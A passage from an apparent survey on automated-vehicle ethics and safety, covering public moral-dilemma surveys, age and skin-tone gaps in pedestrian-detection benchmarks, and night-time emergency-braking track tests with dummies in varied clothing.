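These visitors chose to take part, and they were probably more comfortable with technology than other people in their countries. The researchers counted each country once when they formed the clusters, although one had 101 respondents and another had 448,125. Awad and colleagues say policymakers should not treat the data as the final word, although they take the match with established cultural maps as a good sign. *Event-related potentials reveal incongruent behavior of autonomous vehicles in the moral machine*, a laboratory experiment from 2025, found that its 34 participants also favoured larger groups, humans over pets, and pedestrians over passengers. The sample is far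 too small to test the clusters, but the result suggests that the broad preferences don't depend on who visited the website.

### Probabilities instead of certain deaths

Every crash in the Moral Machine killed somebody. Krügel and Uhl (2022), in *Autonomous vehicles and moral judgments under risk*, tested whether people answer differently when the deaths are uncertain. They ran three online studies with 1,011 Americans, each of whom judged one dilemma. When a trolley was heading for five people, 92 per cent would divert it towards one person on another track. That share was 91 per cent when the five had a 1 per cent chance of getting out of the way, and it fell gradually to 49 per cent as their chance rose to 20, 50 and 80 per cent.

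The even split at the end is what counting expected deaths would predict. If five people each have a 20 per cent chance of dying, the expected number of deaths is one, the same as on the other track, so a person who counted only expected deaths would have no reason to prefer either. But support for diverting the trolley was already falling when the five had a 20 or 50 per cent chance of escape, even though the expected deaths on their track were still 4 and 2.5 respectively. Some participants must have cared about something besides the expected number, perhaps the chance that nobody would die.

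The third study used a case closer to real traffic, in which an empty self-driving car approached a narrow stretch of road and could endanger either five road workers or one. The chance of hitting the one was always 1 per cent, while the chance of hitting the five was 1, 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2 per cent. When the chances were equal, 90 per cent of participants chose to endanger the one, and that share fell as the risk to the five fell, much as it had with the trolley. This is evidence against Nyholm and Smids's view that reasoning about risk is categorically different, at least as a description of how people respond to such questions, but it does not show whether they ought to respond this way.

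In a 2024 study, Krügel and Uhl let people position a self-driving car themselves instead of choosing between two options. A sample of 1,807 Germans, representative by age, gender and federal state, saw the car between two other road users and could move it sideways in 99 steps. Red bars showed the chance of a collision on each side. The overall chance of a collision was lowest in the middle, and any collision would kill everyone involved.

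On average, participants moved the car a modest distance towards the vehicle with fewer people. When the self-driving car was empty, they moved it about 2 of the 99 steps further away for each extra person on the fuller side, so a car with five people got roughly 9 more steps of room than a car with one. The middle position would have given everyone in the two outer cars the same risk, so these participants accepted a less equal division, and a few more collisions, in return for fewer expected deaths.

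The answers were much the same when participants imagined riding in the self-driving car, even though leaving the middle raised their own risk. Suppose the self-driving car carries one passenger and passes between a car with five people on the left and a car with one person on the right. Suppose also that driving in the middle leads to one collision per million passes on each side, and that a collision kills everyone in both cars. That makes eight deaths per million passes, two of them the passenger's. If the car moves right until collisions on the left halve and collisions on the right double, total deaths fall to seven, but the passenger's rise to 2.5. Participants seem to have understood this, since 99 of 108 people in a follow-up correctly said that the middle was safest for them.

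Krügel and Uhl concluded that people are more altruistic about small risks than about certain death. Their next study, *The global consensus on the risk management of autonomous driving* (2025), covered almost 11,000 participants in eight countries. In every country, the vast majority weighed the probability of an accident against its severity instead of just minimising the probability, and Krügel and Uhl report that the social dilemma disappeared.

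"Disappeared" may be too strong a word for what happened to the conflict in the German study, which asked people where the car *should* drive. Most participants in 2015 also approved of cars that would sacrifice them, and the conflict appeared when Bonnefon and colleagues asked which car they would buy. Krügel and Uhl did not ask that question, or ask anyone to imagine being the person whose risk went up, alone in the right-hand car or on a bicycle. They suggest repeating the experiment with real money, which participants would lose if "their" car crashed. That would be a better test of self-interest, though still a mild one.

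The agreement between the eight countries may reflect the narrower question people were asked. Those findings concern probability, severity and cyclists, whereas the Moral Machine clusters disagreed most visibly about features such as age, sex and status.

The evidence on cyclists is thin. The German participants gave a cyclist slightly more room than a car with one occupant, but the difference could be chance (p = 0.088). Every collision in that study killed everyone involved, so it could not measure how much extra room people would give a cyclist for being easier to injure. In the later study, participants in all eight countries gave cyclists no extra priority beyond what their greater vulnerability accounted for.

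People often favour whatever a car would do by default. Meder, Fleischhut and colleagues (2019), in *How Should Autonomous Cars Drive?*, found this preference in two studies with 1,638 participants, who judged critical traffic situations with uncertain or unknown consequences. The German slider had no default, because the car started at a random position. People might be less willing to move a car already driving down the middle of its lane.

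People's own safety still seems to matter to them when the numbers are less extreme than in 2015. *Risk of Injury in Moral Dilemmas With Autonomous Vehicles* (de Melo, Marsella and Gratch, 2021) reports four experiments in which participants programmed their own cars to save either the driver or five pedestrians. Most chose the pedestrians, but the risk of injury they perceived affected their choice.

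### Virtual roads and ordinary traffic

People may also act differently when driving than when answering a questionnaire. In *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism* (2017), participants drove a car through dilemmas in virtual reality. The researchers expected them to spare larger groups and younger people, to protect pedestrians on the pavement, who have not accepted the risk of stepping into the road, and to consider sacrificing themselves if the harm to others was great enough. As the title indicates, keeping the total harm low explained most of the decisions.

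*Goodness behind a wheel* (Cecchini, Pflanzer and colleagues, 2026) describes similar results from other driving simulators. It also cites an experiment that found no significant difference in whom people sacrificed across written dilemmas, desktop video and a virtual-reality headset. Realistic graphics therefore don't seem to change the answers much, although the harm in a simulator is still hypothetical.

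Cecchini and colleagues mainly criticise researchers for concentrating on life-and-death choices. They asked 457 professional ethicists, and then a group of laypeople, to judge ordinary traffic situations. The situations varied in the driver's character, whether the driver kept to the rules and whether there was a collision. Character affected the judgements most consistently. Ethicists who favoured different moral theories also tended to agree about these cases, which gives some hope that a car could be programmed without first settling which theory is right. An automated car has no character in the human sense, but Cecchini and colleagues think its driving style could play a similar role. If so, people might object to a car that passes a cyclist aggressively even if it has calculated the risk correctly.

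### Public preferences as design input

Survey answers can be turned into numbers for a planner. Gros, Kester and colleagues (2025), in *Modelling societal preferences for automated vehicle behaviour with ethical goal functions*, gave 89 Dutch university students 24 dilemmas each. The possible outcomes differed in six attributes, among them physical harm, legality, moral responsibility and "fair innings", meaning whether a person has had the chance to live a full life. The researchers then fitted a standard model of choice, in which each outcome $i$ has a score $U_i$, the weighted sum of its attributes, and the probability that a student picks it is

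$$P(i) = \frac{e^{U_i}}{\sum_j e^{U_j}}$$

The fitting process finds the weights that make the students' choices most likely. Those weights could go into a cost function with their signs reversed. The model correctly predicted 63.8 per cent of choices. It uses one set of weights for everybody, which averages out any disagreement between the students.

Krügel and Uhl favour training cars on the public's judgements, gathered from a representative sample or through a popular vote. Under contract theories of ethics, people may impose a risk if those affected have agreed to it, and Krügel and Uhl think that training a car this way could count as a form of collective consent. They argue that a car can follow a principle people endorsed beforehand, whereas drivers tend to put themselves first in the moment. Awad and colleagues add that citizens may refuse to use the cars if they reject the principles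 that experts choose.

However, the average survey answer is weak consent, because a cyclist who disagrees with the majority still bears the risk. *What should AI see?* (2022), a paper on public opinion and machine perception, supports Himmelreich's concern about discriminatory preferences, particularly those affecting vulnerable minorities. It adds that following each region's views could lead to moral relativism. In his 2024 dissertation, Krügel cites Nyholm's objection that surveys only collect preferences, while ethics requires arguments for and against them.

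In 2017, Germany's ethics commission on automated driving ruled out any distinction by age. A year later, Awad and colleagues reported that the preference for sparing the young was among the strongest in their data. They do not conclude that Germany should change its rule, but they warn that officials who treat children like everyone else will have to explain why, and should expect a strong backlash the first time a car sacrifices children in a dilemma.

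A serious argument for sparing children is that they have more years of life to lose, but it doesn't depend on how many people chose to spare them. Moral Machine visitors also preferred, less strongly, to spare executives over homeless people. Anyone who wants designers to follow the preference for children but ignore the one for executives needs a moral reason beyond the survey results.

*Ethical Decision-Making for Self-Driving Vehicles* recommends combining ethically grounded principles with socially shared ones. This seems the most sensible way to use the surveys. The surveys are more helpful for deciding how to trade the probability of a crash against its severity, where the answers are fairly consistent, than for deciding whose life counts for more. In Gros and colleagues' model, for example, a designer could leave out fair innings and re-estimate the other weights from dilemmas that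 do not mention age.

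## Benchmark tests of who pedestrian detectors miss

A car can weigh a child's safety against its passenger's only if its software has detected the child. Researchers test detection with benchmarks, collections of street images in which people have drawn a box around each pedestrian. They run a detector on the images and compare its boxes with the ones people drew. If they also label each pedestrian's apparent age, sex or skin tone, they can check whether the detector misses some groups more often than others.

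### How researchers score a detection

A detector's box rarely matches the human one exactly, so researchers divide the area that the two boxes share by the total area that they cover, a measure known as intersection over union:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\text{area of overlap}}{\text{area of union}}$$

Most pedestrian benchmarks count a person as detected if the area shared by the detector's box and the person's labelled box is more than 50 per cent of the total area the two boxes cover. Suppose a pedestrian's box is 40 pixels wide and 100 high, and the detector draws a box of the same size 10 pixels too far to the left. The shared area is 30 pixels wide and the total area is 50 pixels wide, so the overlap is 60 per cent and the pedestrian counts as detected. Under a stricter 75 per cent rule, the same box would be a miss, although the detector has found a person in nearly the right place.

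The miss rate is the share of people present in the images whom the detector fails to find:

$$\text{miss rate} = \frac{\text{people missed}}{\text{people missed} + \text{people detected}}$$

The miss-rate gap is the difference between two groups' miss rates, in percentage points. If a detector misses 30 of 100 children and 10 of 100 adults, the gap is 20 points. Miss rates don't include false alarms, so an engineer could improve every group's miss rate just by lowering the detector's confidence threshold.

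### Early tests on skin tone and age

In *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection*, Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern (2019) compared how well detectors find people with lighter and darker skin. They used BDD100K, a set of driving images from New York and the San Francisco Bay Area, and sorted pedestrians into two groups with a scale that dermatologists use to predict sunburn. Even a single annotator labelled the skin tone of small, distant figures inconsistently from one occasion to the next, so they kept only people whose bounding boxes covered at least 10,000 pixels. That left 387 lighter-skinned and 100 darker-skinned people in the test images.

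They measured average precision, which falls when a detector misses people or marks things that are not people. Under the 75 per cent overlap rule, eight detectors averaged 67.1 per cent for lighter-skinned people and 55.9 for darker-skinned people. Under the 50 per cent rule, the averages were 92.0 and 91.4. The detectors were therefore finding both groups about equally well, but drawing less accurate boxes around people with darker skin. An inaccurate box matters if the software uses it to locate the person, but it is a much smaller problem than missing the person entirely.

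The gap under the strict rule remained when Wilson and colleagues removed partly hidden people from the test. Their night-time images showed the opposite pattern, but only 15 of the people in them had darker skin. They calculated that confirming a true gap of 5 points would take about 12,000 lighter-skinned and 4,000 darker-skinned people, so their sample could only suggest a problem.

In the same year, Brandão (2019), in *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms*, tested 33 detectors, most of which used techniques older than deep learning. He labelled 589 pedestrians by hand, about 41 of them children. Of the 33 detectors, 27 missed children more often than adults, including all 24 with overall miss rates below 30 per cent. The average gap was about 4 percentage points across all 33 detectors and 7 across the best 24. The detectors also missed women slightly more often than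 men, but that difference could be due to chance.

All 24 detectors were tested on the same 41 or so children, so their agreement is weaker evidence of an age gap than it may seem. If a few of those children happened to be crouching or badly lit, every detector would have done worse on them. Confirming the age gap required a test with more children.

### Eight detectors and 591 children

Li, Sarro and colleagues (2023) ran a much larger test in *Unveiling the Blind Spots*. They took 8,311 images from four datasets, including BDD100K and images of European cities by day and by night, and kept only pedestrians who were at least 50 pixels tall and hardly hidden. Two people independently labelled each pedestrian's age group and sex, and a third helped settle disagreements. The final set contained 19,524 adults and 591 children.

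Four of the eight detectors were general ones, which also find cars and traffic lights, and four were built for pedestrians. Li and colleagues used them as released, with a 50 per cent overlap rule for matching detections to pedestrians. The last two columns below are calculated from the published miss rates.

| Detector | Type | Children missed | Adults missed | Gap in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
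| YOLOX | General | 42.47% | 12.64% | 29.8 | 3.4 |
| RetinaNet | General | 44.33% | 14.36% | 30.0 | 3.1 |
| Faster R-CNN | General | 26.06% | 5.24% | 20.8 | 5.0 |
| Cascade R-CNN | General | 26.57% | 5.12% | 21.4 | 5.2 |
| ALFNet | Pedestrian | 53.47% | 36.62% | 16.9 | 1.5 |
| CSP | Pedestrian | 50.42% | 37.74% | 12.7 | 1.3 |
| MGAN | Pedestrian | 46.53% | 33.58% | 13.0 | 1.4 |
| PRNet | Pedestrian | 61.25% | 44.69% | 16.6 | 1.4 |
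| Average | | 43.89% | 23.75% | 20.1 | 1.8 |

All eight detectors missed children more often than adults in every dataset, and the difference was statistically significant in 30 of the 32 combinations of detector and dataset. That makes the age gap the best-supported finding in this literature, at least for detectors of this generation. The newest of the eight, YOLOX, dates from 2021.

The average miss rate rose from 41.25 per cent by day to 63.20 per cent at night for children, and from 18.80 to 37.72 per cent for adults. The gap therefore grew from 22.5 to 25.5 points, and Li and colleagues conclude that darkness worsens the bias against children. Darkness is clearly associated with more misses for both groups, but whether it widens the gap is uncertain, and the evidence for that is weaker than the evidence for the gap itself. Their percentages imply that only 71 of the 591 children appeared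 in night images, so few that chance alone could easily shift one detector's miss rate by 6 points. The night images also came partly from different places.

The results for rain are weaker still. The gap grew only from 21.3 to 21.6 points, and the rainy images seem to have contained just 20 children.

Overall, the detectors missed women more often than men by 1.19 points, a gap that could be due to chance. The difference was only 0.09 points by day but 3.37 points at night, when all eight detectors missed women more often, six of them by a statistically significant margin. The night-time result is based on well over a thousand people of each sex, so it deserves more confidence than the night-time result for children. Women's shorter average height can't fully explain the gap, because it would affect the daytime images too.

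### Points, ratios and children missed

Whether Faster R-CNN or PRNet looks less fair to children depends on the measure. Faster R-CNN missed 26.06 per cent of children and 5.24 per cent of adults, while PRNet missed 61.25 and 44.69 per cent. The gaps are fairly close, at about 21 and 17 percentage points. Faster R-CNN looks far less fair when the miss rates are compared as a ratio, because it was five times as likely to miss a child as an adult, against 1.4 times for PRNet. But PRNet looks less fair on detection rates, since it was 70 per cent as likely to detect a child as an adult, compared with 78 per cent for Faster R-CNN.

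A parent would presumably prefer Faster R-CNN, which misses 26 per cent of children, to the detector that misses 61 per cent. Maximin leads to the same choice, because Faster R-CNN has the lowest miss rate for the worst-off group. A company that cared only about equality would choose CSP, which has the smallest gap and ratio between groups but misses half the children. Equal risk has the same problem as a principle for planners, since it can favour a more equal option that puts people at greater risk.

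In Brandão's 2019 test, the most accurate detector missed children almost twice as often as adults, yet it still found more children than the runner-up did. He argues that this makes choosing a detector a value judgement, and that the choice would have been harder if the most accurate detector had found fewer children than the runner-up.

Of the eight detectors, the general ones missed far fewer children and adults than the pedestrian-specific ones, but their average gap between the two age groups was larger, at 25.5 percentage points against 14.8. Replacing PRNet with Faster R-CNN would make children safer but leave them with a larger share of the remaining risk. On a street with equal numbers of children and adults, children would make up 58 per cent of the people missed by PRNet and 83 per cent of those missed by Faster R-CNN. Li and colleagues suggest that fairness and accuracy can improve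 together, because the detectors had both lower miss rates and smaller gaps by day than at night, but that compares lighting conditions rather than detectors.

### The skin-tone result that changed

The first version of *Bias Behind the Wheel* (2023), which Li and colleagues posted under another title on 5 August 2023, had a different headline finding. Later that month, King's College London announced in a press release, *Driverless cars worse at detecting children and darker-skinned pedestrians say scientists* (2023), that detection was just over 7.5 per cent more accurate for light-skinned pedestrians. It attributed the gap to training images that contained more people with light skin. Jie Zhang, one of the researchers, said that car makers keep their detection software secret but usually build on the same open-source systems, so "we can be quite sure" that their software has the same problem.

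The figure spread quickly. Biometric Update's *autonomous cars may have a person detection bias problem with complexions* gave it as 7.52 per cent, and 9.68 per cent at night. The OECD's *Study Finds AI Bias in Autonomous Vehicle Pedestrian Detection Systems* (2023), an entry in a database of AI incidents, classified the finding as an incident, although the research involved only photographs.

In the revised paper the gap has gone. The average miss rates are 30.15 per cent for lighter-skinned people and 29.71 for darker-skinned people, a difference of 0.44 points in the opposite direction. Both versions include a breakdown by detector for dry weather, and comparing them reveals where the original gap came from:

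| Detector | First version: lighter skin | First version: darker skin | Revised: lighter skin | Revised: darker skin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOX | 6.50% | 33.68% | 4.19% | 3.47% |
| RetinaNet | 8.77% | 33.16% | 6.56% | 3.81% |
| Average of the other six | 32.2% | 33.5% | 32.2% | 33.3% |

Two detectors, YOLOX and RetinaNet, accounted for nearly all of the change between the versions. Their miss rates for darker-skinned people fell by about nine-tenths, while the results for the other six detectors hardly changed. The tables include no explanation for the drop. Switching to a larger model could have lowered YOLOX's miss rates, but it would be odd for that to help darker-skinned people so much and lighter-skinned people so little, and for the same pattern to appear with RetinaNet. An error in processing the first set of results seems more likely.

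Results also varied among the detectors included in the revised average. All four general detectors missed lighter-skinned people more often than darker-skinned people, by up to 3.9 points, and three of those differences were significant. Three of the four pedestrian-specific detectors missed darker-skinned people more often, by up to 3.4 points.

The new result agrees with what Wilson and colleagues found under the 50 per cent rule, but doesn't independently confirm it, because Li and colleagues took their skin-tone labels from Wilson's team. Both tests therefore cover only people close enough to the camera to fill 10,000 pixels. They can't rule out a gap between skin tones for people further away, at the distances where a fast car has to start braking. The evidence no longer supports the claim that these detectors generally overlook darker-skinned pedestrians, but it doesn't disprove it.

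The university's press release still gives the original figure. Li, Chen and colleagues presented the journal version, *Bias behind the Wheel* (2025), at a software-engineering conference. Its abstract, however, reports the age gap and the night-time gap against women but does not mention a gap for skin tone.

### Why children are harder to detect

Children are smaller, so they take up fewer pixels. A person's height in an image is roughly

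$$h = f \times \frac{\text{real height}}{\text{distance}}$$

where $f$ is the camera's focal length measured in pixels. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, an adult 1.75 metres tall is 50 pixels high at 35 metres, and a child of 1.10 metres reaches 50 pixels only at 22 metres. Suppose a detector works reliably from 50 pixels upwards. The car in the first section, which needs about 21 metres to stop from 50 km/h, would have 14 metres to spare for the adult and one metre for the child. At 30 km/h it needs only 9 metres, so it could stop comfortably for both. A lower speed can therefore make up for part of a detector's weakness with children.

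The scoring rule also penalises small boxes. In the earlier example, a 10-pixel error left the adult-sized box with an overlap of 60 per cent. If the box were half as wide, the same error would reduce the overlap to 33 per cent, and the detection would count as a miss.

Li and colleagues found that children's boxes and the boxes of undetected pedestrians both tended to be small. This fits the explanation that size causes the misses but doesn't prove it, because small boxes could coincide with other difficulties. Brandão suggests two. Children run, sit and bend down more than adults do, so their outlines vary more, and they are scarce in training images, partly because they are at school when researchers take the pictures. Comparing children with adults whose boxes are the same height would help separate these causes. The distinction matters because more training images can correct for scarcity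 but can't add detail to the image of a distant child.

### From a missed frame to a collision

The benchmarks score single images, but a car's camera takes many each second, and a child appears larger in them as the car approaches. A miss rate of 26 per cent therefore does not mean that a car would hit 26 per cent of the children in its path.

If a detector had five chances to spot each pedestrian and its misses were independent, Faster R-CNN's miss rates imply that it would miss a child all five times in about 12 of 10,000 encounters, and an adult in about 4 of 10 million. The child's risk would then be about 3,000 times the adult's, compared with five times in a single image. If the detector instead missed the same people every time, five chances would be no better than one. Real driving must fall between these extremes, because whatever hides a child in one image, such as a dark coat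 against a dark hedge, is usually still there a fifteenth of a second later. Single-image benchmarks therefore cannot establish how large the gap in collisions would be, or even whether it would be larger than the gap in miss rates.

Cars also use tracking software, which links detections from successive images so that the car doesn't immediately lose track of a person who drops out of one image. Liu, Saunier and Bilodeau (2026), in *PMMA*, tested three trackers on video of people with wheelchairs, canes and walkers in a car park. In one clip that should have produced 35 tracks, the best combination of detector and tracker produced 451, because it repeatedly lost people and started new tracks for them. A new track has no record of the person's earlier movement, which the car needs to predict where they will go next. The best combination did much better on another clip, producing 34 tracks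 instead of 17.

Other sensors may detect pedestrians that a camera misses. Lidar measures distance with its own laser light, so darkness should affect it less than a camera. Brandão notes that lidar was the most common sensor in automated vehicles, so real crash outcomes would probably differ from his results. He also warns that the data used to train lidar detectors could be skewed in similar ways. Smaller people also reflect fewer laser pulses. A child of 1.10 metres with an adult's proportions presents about 40 per cent of the area of an adult of 1.75 metres, and so reflects about 40 per cent as many pulses at the same distance. Radar also works in the dark, but a small body generally reflects less of its signal.

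Even perfect detection prevents a collision only if the rest of the software brakes the car, so tests of complete cars are needed alongside these benchmarks.

### Wheelchairs, canes and walkers

Researchers know much less about people who use mobility aids, mainly because the standard datasets do not label them. Liu and colleagues list several datasets that put every pedestrian in one category, including four widely used in automated driving research: KITTI, Waymo, Cityscapes and nuScenes. A detector could miss every wheelchair user in such a dataset and nobody would notice from its score. Ni, Kühnel and Jiang (2025), in *Thermal Detection of People with Mobility Restrictions for Barrier Reduction*, cite a death rate in car-related accidents that is 36 per cent higher for wheelchair users than for standing pedestrians.

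For *Comparison Of Deep Object Detectors On A New Vulnerable Pedestrian Dataset* (2022), Sharma, Hade and Tian collected 2,000 images from the internet and sorted the people in them into children, elderly people, people with a visible disability and everyone else. They trained five detectors on most of the images and tested them on the rest. Detection scores were highest for people with disabilities. With YOLOX, average precision was 0.68 for them, 0.56 for children, 0.52 for elderly people and 0.48 for everyone else. Sharma and colleagues think the regular shapes of wheelchairs and canes may have helped.

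Results on Liu and colleagues' dataset were similar for wheelchairs but not for canes. The dataset has about 28,000 annotated images from a camera on a four-metre pole, and seven detectors were trained on it. Under the 50 per cent rule, YOLOX scored 88.9 per cent for people in self-propelled wheelchairs, 66.2 per cent for pedestrians without an aid and 16.2 per cent for people with canes. No detector scored above 27 per cent for people with canes.

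Both tests required the detector to name the right category as well as find the person, so a low score does not necessarily mean that the detector missed the person. The detectors often labelled cane users as ordinary pedestrians, since a cane is only a few pixels wide. A car that made this mistake would still detect someone to brake for, but it might overestimate how fast the person can cross. The low scores for elderly people have a similar explanation. Sharma's team counted anyone who looked 50 or older as elderly, and some detectors confused these people with younger adults.

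The high scores for wheelchairs should also be treated with caution. People with disabilities made up 16 per cent of the boxes in Sharma's dataset, far more than a detector would encounter in ordinary street images. Liu's wheelchair users were graduate students who took turns with three wheelchairs, two walkers and two canes, all on one day in one car park. The experiments show that detectors can learn to recognise a wheelchair given enough examples, but they do not measure how often a detector trained on ordinary traffic misses a wheelchair user. That figure is needed to compare wheelchair users' risk with other people's.

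### Attempts to close the gaps

One repair changes how much each person counts during training. A detector learns by reducing a total error, and in the data that Wilson and colleagues used, lighter-skinned people outnumbered darker-skinned people by about 3.5 to 1, so they had more influence on that total. The researchers multiplied the error for darker-skinned people by a weight and trained the detector again:

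| Weight on darker-skinned people | Lighter skin | Darker skin | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.8 | 53.5 | 6.3 |
| 2 | 60.8 | 55.7 | 5.1 |
| 3 | 63.4 | 58.3 | 5.1 |
| 5 | 63.0 | 57.3 | 5.7 |
| 10 | 62.1 | 56.3 | 5.8 |

The figures are average precision under the 75 per cent rule. A weight of 3 raised the scores of both groups, but most of the gap between them remained. Heavier weights did no better. The test included only 100 darker-skinned people, so the differences between the rows may not mean much, and it would be unwise to assume that reweighting always helps everyone.

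The wheelchair results suggest that more training data can help detectors with scarce groups, but it matters which data developers add. In Brandão's test, 21 detectors trained on one dataset had an average age gap of 4 points, while six trained on that dataset and a second, larger one had a gap of 10. The six also differed in design, so the extra data may not have caused the larger gap, but it evidently did not close it. Images of children are also hard to collect, because of privacy and because some countries may restrict photographing them.

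A higher-resolution camera captures small or distant pedestrians in more pixels. Doubling the resolution in each dimension, with the same field of view, would increase the distance at which the child in the earlier example reaches 50 pixels from 22 metres to 44. But this helps only if the software processes the larger image at full size, and the detectors that Sharma and colleagues tested worked on images of 512 or 640 pixels a side. The larger image would also have four times as many pixels to process, and any extra delay adds to the stopping distance.

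The detector's design also matters. In the car-park test by Liu and colleagues, CenterNet scored 46.9 on boxes smaller than 32 by 32 pixels and 45.0 on large ones, while DETR scored 0.0 and 38.6. A buyer who compared only overall scores would rank YOLOX first, even though it scored 14.8 on small boxes.

Li and colleagues propose compensating for darkness and low contrast by brightening images before the detector processes them. Their evidence is that detectors did better on images that were already bright. This doesn't establish that brightening a dark image would help, because brightening cannot restore detail the camera never recorded. A thermal camera can record some of that detail because it detects body heat. Ni and colleagues mounted eight thermal cameras at a road junction and collected 11,196 images across all four seasons, with separate labels for people with wheelchairs, walkers,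 crutches and canes. Their detector outperformed existing ones on these images, although people with mobility aids were still rare in the data and thermal cameras have low resolution.

The system is designed to control traffic lights rather than cars. When it detects somebody with a walking impairment on the crossing, it extends the pedestrian green light by up to six seconds, whether or not the approaching cars have detected the person.

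## Track tests of braking systems with dummies

Researchers drive a car at a dummy to find out whether the car will stop for a pedestrian, not just detect one in a photograph. Most of these tests cover automatic emergency braking, a driver-assistance function that brakes when it detects an imminent collision. The cars are on sale to the public, so outsiders can test them even though manufacturers keep the software secret.

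A motorised platform carries a dummy across a closed track while the car approaches at a set speed. The testers time the two so that they will collide if the car does not brake, and they control the lighting, the headlamps and the dummy's clothes. The car stops only if its sensors detect the dummy, its software recognises the danger and its brakes act in time, so a collision does not show which of these steps failed.

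If the car hits the dummy, the testers work out how much speed it lost first:

$$\text{speed reduction} = \frac{v_{\text{start of braking}} - v_{\text{impact}}}{v_{\text{start of braking}}}$$

A car that slows from 40 to 20 km/h before hitting a pedestrian has cut its speed by 50 per cent and its kinetic energy by 75 per cent. The car has still failed to avoid the collision, but the pedestrian could survive with much milder injuries than at 40 km/h.

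### Three cars and four outfits

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research group backed by insurers, has tested whether a pedestrian's clothing affects the braking. Kidd and Spivey (2025), in *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, drove three small 2023 SUVs at 40 km/h towards an adult dummy on a crossing at night. They dressed it in black, in white, in black with a reflective running jacket, or in black with reflective strips on the limbs and joints. The crossing was unlit or had 10 or 20 lux of lighting, the higher figure being the US federal recommendation. The average speed reductions with low beams come from IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025):

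| Car | Lighting | Black | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda CR-V | None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| | 10 lux | 9% | 0% | 0% | 95% |
| | 20 lux | 39% | 0% | 0% | 62% |
| Mazda CX-5 | None | 30% | 53% | 0% | 38% |
| | 10 lux | 31% | 58% | 0% | 33% |
| | 20 lux | 84% | 62% | 0% | 32% |
| Subaru Forester | None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| | 10 lux | 100% | 100% | 82% | 100% |
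| | 20 lux | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The Subaru hit the dummy in one of 53 runs, the Honda in 84 per cent of its runs and the Mazda in 88 per cent. With the dummy in black and no street lighting, high beams raised the Honda's speed reduction from 0 to 40 per cent and the Mazda's from 30 to 68 per cent.

The reflective strips produced the most worrying result. At 20 lux, the Mazda lost 84 per cent of its speed for a dummy in black, but it did not slow at all when the same clothes had strips added. The Honda never slowed for a dummy wearing the strips either. The strips help human drivers because the moving joints form a recognisable pattern of someone walking. Kidd and Spivey suggest that the software may have detected a set of separate shapes instead of a whole body.

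Each figure in the table averages at most six runs, so the Honda's better result for white clothing at 10 lux than at 20 is weak evidence of a real difference. The zeros for the strips are more convincing because they appear at every lighting level in two cars.

Road workers still have good reason to wear their strips, because emergency braking matters mainly when the driver fails to react, and the strips make that less likely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5 per cent of drivers would react too late to a worker without strips, and that the system would prevent half of those collisions. That leaves 2.5 collisions per 100 encounters. If the strips cut late reactions to 1 per cent but stop the system from working, one collision per 100 remains. In this example, the worker is safer with the strips, but would be safer still if the braking system recognised workers wearing them.

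### Crashes on lit and unlit roads

Crash records show a similar weakness in the dark. IIHS's *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes — but not in the dark* (2022) describes Jessica Cicchino's study of nearly 1,500 police-reported pedestrian crashes involving cars from the 2017 to 2020 model years. She compared the same models with and without pedestrian braking, adjusting for headlight quality and the drivers' age and sex. Cars with the system had 27 per cent fewer pedestrian crashes and 30 per cent fewer that caused injury.

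For about 650 of the crashes, she also had details of the lighting, speed limit and manoeuvre. The system was associated with 32 per cent lower odds of a pedestrian crash in daylight and 33 per cent lower odds under artificial light. She found no benefit at night on unlit roads, on roads with limits of 50 mph (80 km/h) or more, or when the car was turning. With so few crashes in each category, the analysis could have missed a small benefit, and newer systems may do better.

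People on unlit roads now bear a larger share of the remaining risk, although these systems have not made them less safe. If lit and unlit roads each had 100 pedestrian crashes, a system that prevented 33 on lit roads and none on unlit roads would raise the unlit roads' share of crashes from 50 to 60 per cent. About three-quarters of fatal pedestrian crashes in the United States happen at night.

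### Progress since 2019

Braking at night has improved. *Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Evaluation* (2025), by the American motoring organisation AAA, covers a Honda Accord, a Toyota Camry, a Chevrolet Malibu and a Tesla Model 3 from the 2024 and 2025 model years. At 40 km/h in the dark, they avoided an adult dummy in ordinary clothes in 60 per cent of runs. In AAA's comparable 2019 test, the cars hit the dummy in every run. Fortune's *Automatic braking not effective at spotting nighttime pedestrians* (2022) covered an IIHS night test in which more than half of 23 cars failed to detect the dummy or slowed too late.

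Streetsblog USA's *'Embarrassment': Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Still Flawed at Night* (2025) described the other 40 per cent of AAA's runs as failures to detect the dummy. But AAA's figure, which is high for such a modest speed, is for collisions, and a car may detect a person and still brake too late.

AAA also dressed the dummy in the highest class of American high-visibility clothing. The cars avoided it in 95 per cent of daytime runs. At night the results ranged from better avoidance than with ordinary clothes to "complete loss of detection". Kidd and Spivey, who had put their strips on black clothes, wondered whether the bright fabric of real safety clothing would solve the problem. AAA's results indicate that it does not solve it for every car.

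In both clothing studies the dummy always crossed the road, and other positions may be harder. In NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), the US road-safety regulator describes night tests of six 2023 models. The table gives the number that met its requirements:

| Dummy's movement | High beams | Low beams |
|---|---|---|
| Crossing from the right | 5 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
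| Standing in the road | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Walking along the road, away from the car | 4 of 6 | 1 of 6 |

Six cars are too few for firm conclusions, but the last row matters to anyone who has to walk along an unlit road without a pavement.

The rule will require new cars to pass all these tests without touching the dummy. It was due to apply to most manufacturers from September 2029, but in November 2026 the regulator proposed a delay to 2031. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* attributes the delay to slower technical progress than expected and to preliminary tests in which 2025 models still had trouble at high speeds and in low light. Perez (2026), in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*, quotes a safety group that calls the delay unnecessary, and odd given that the same department is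 speeding up the deployment of automated vehicles.

### Child dummies

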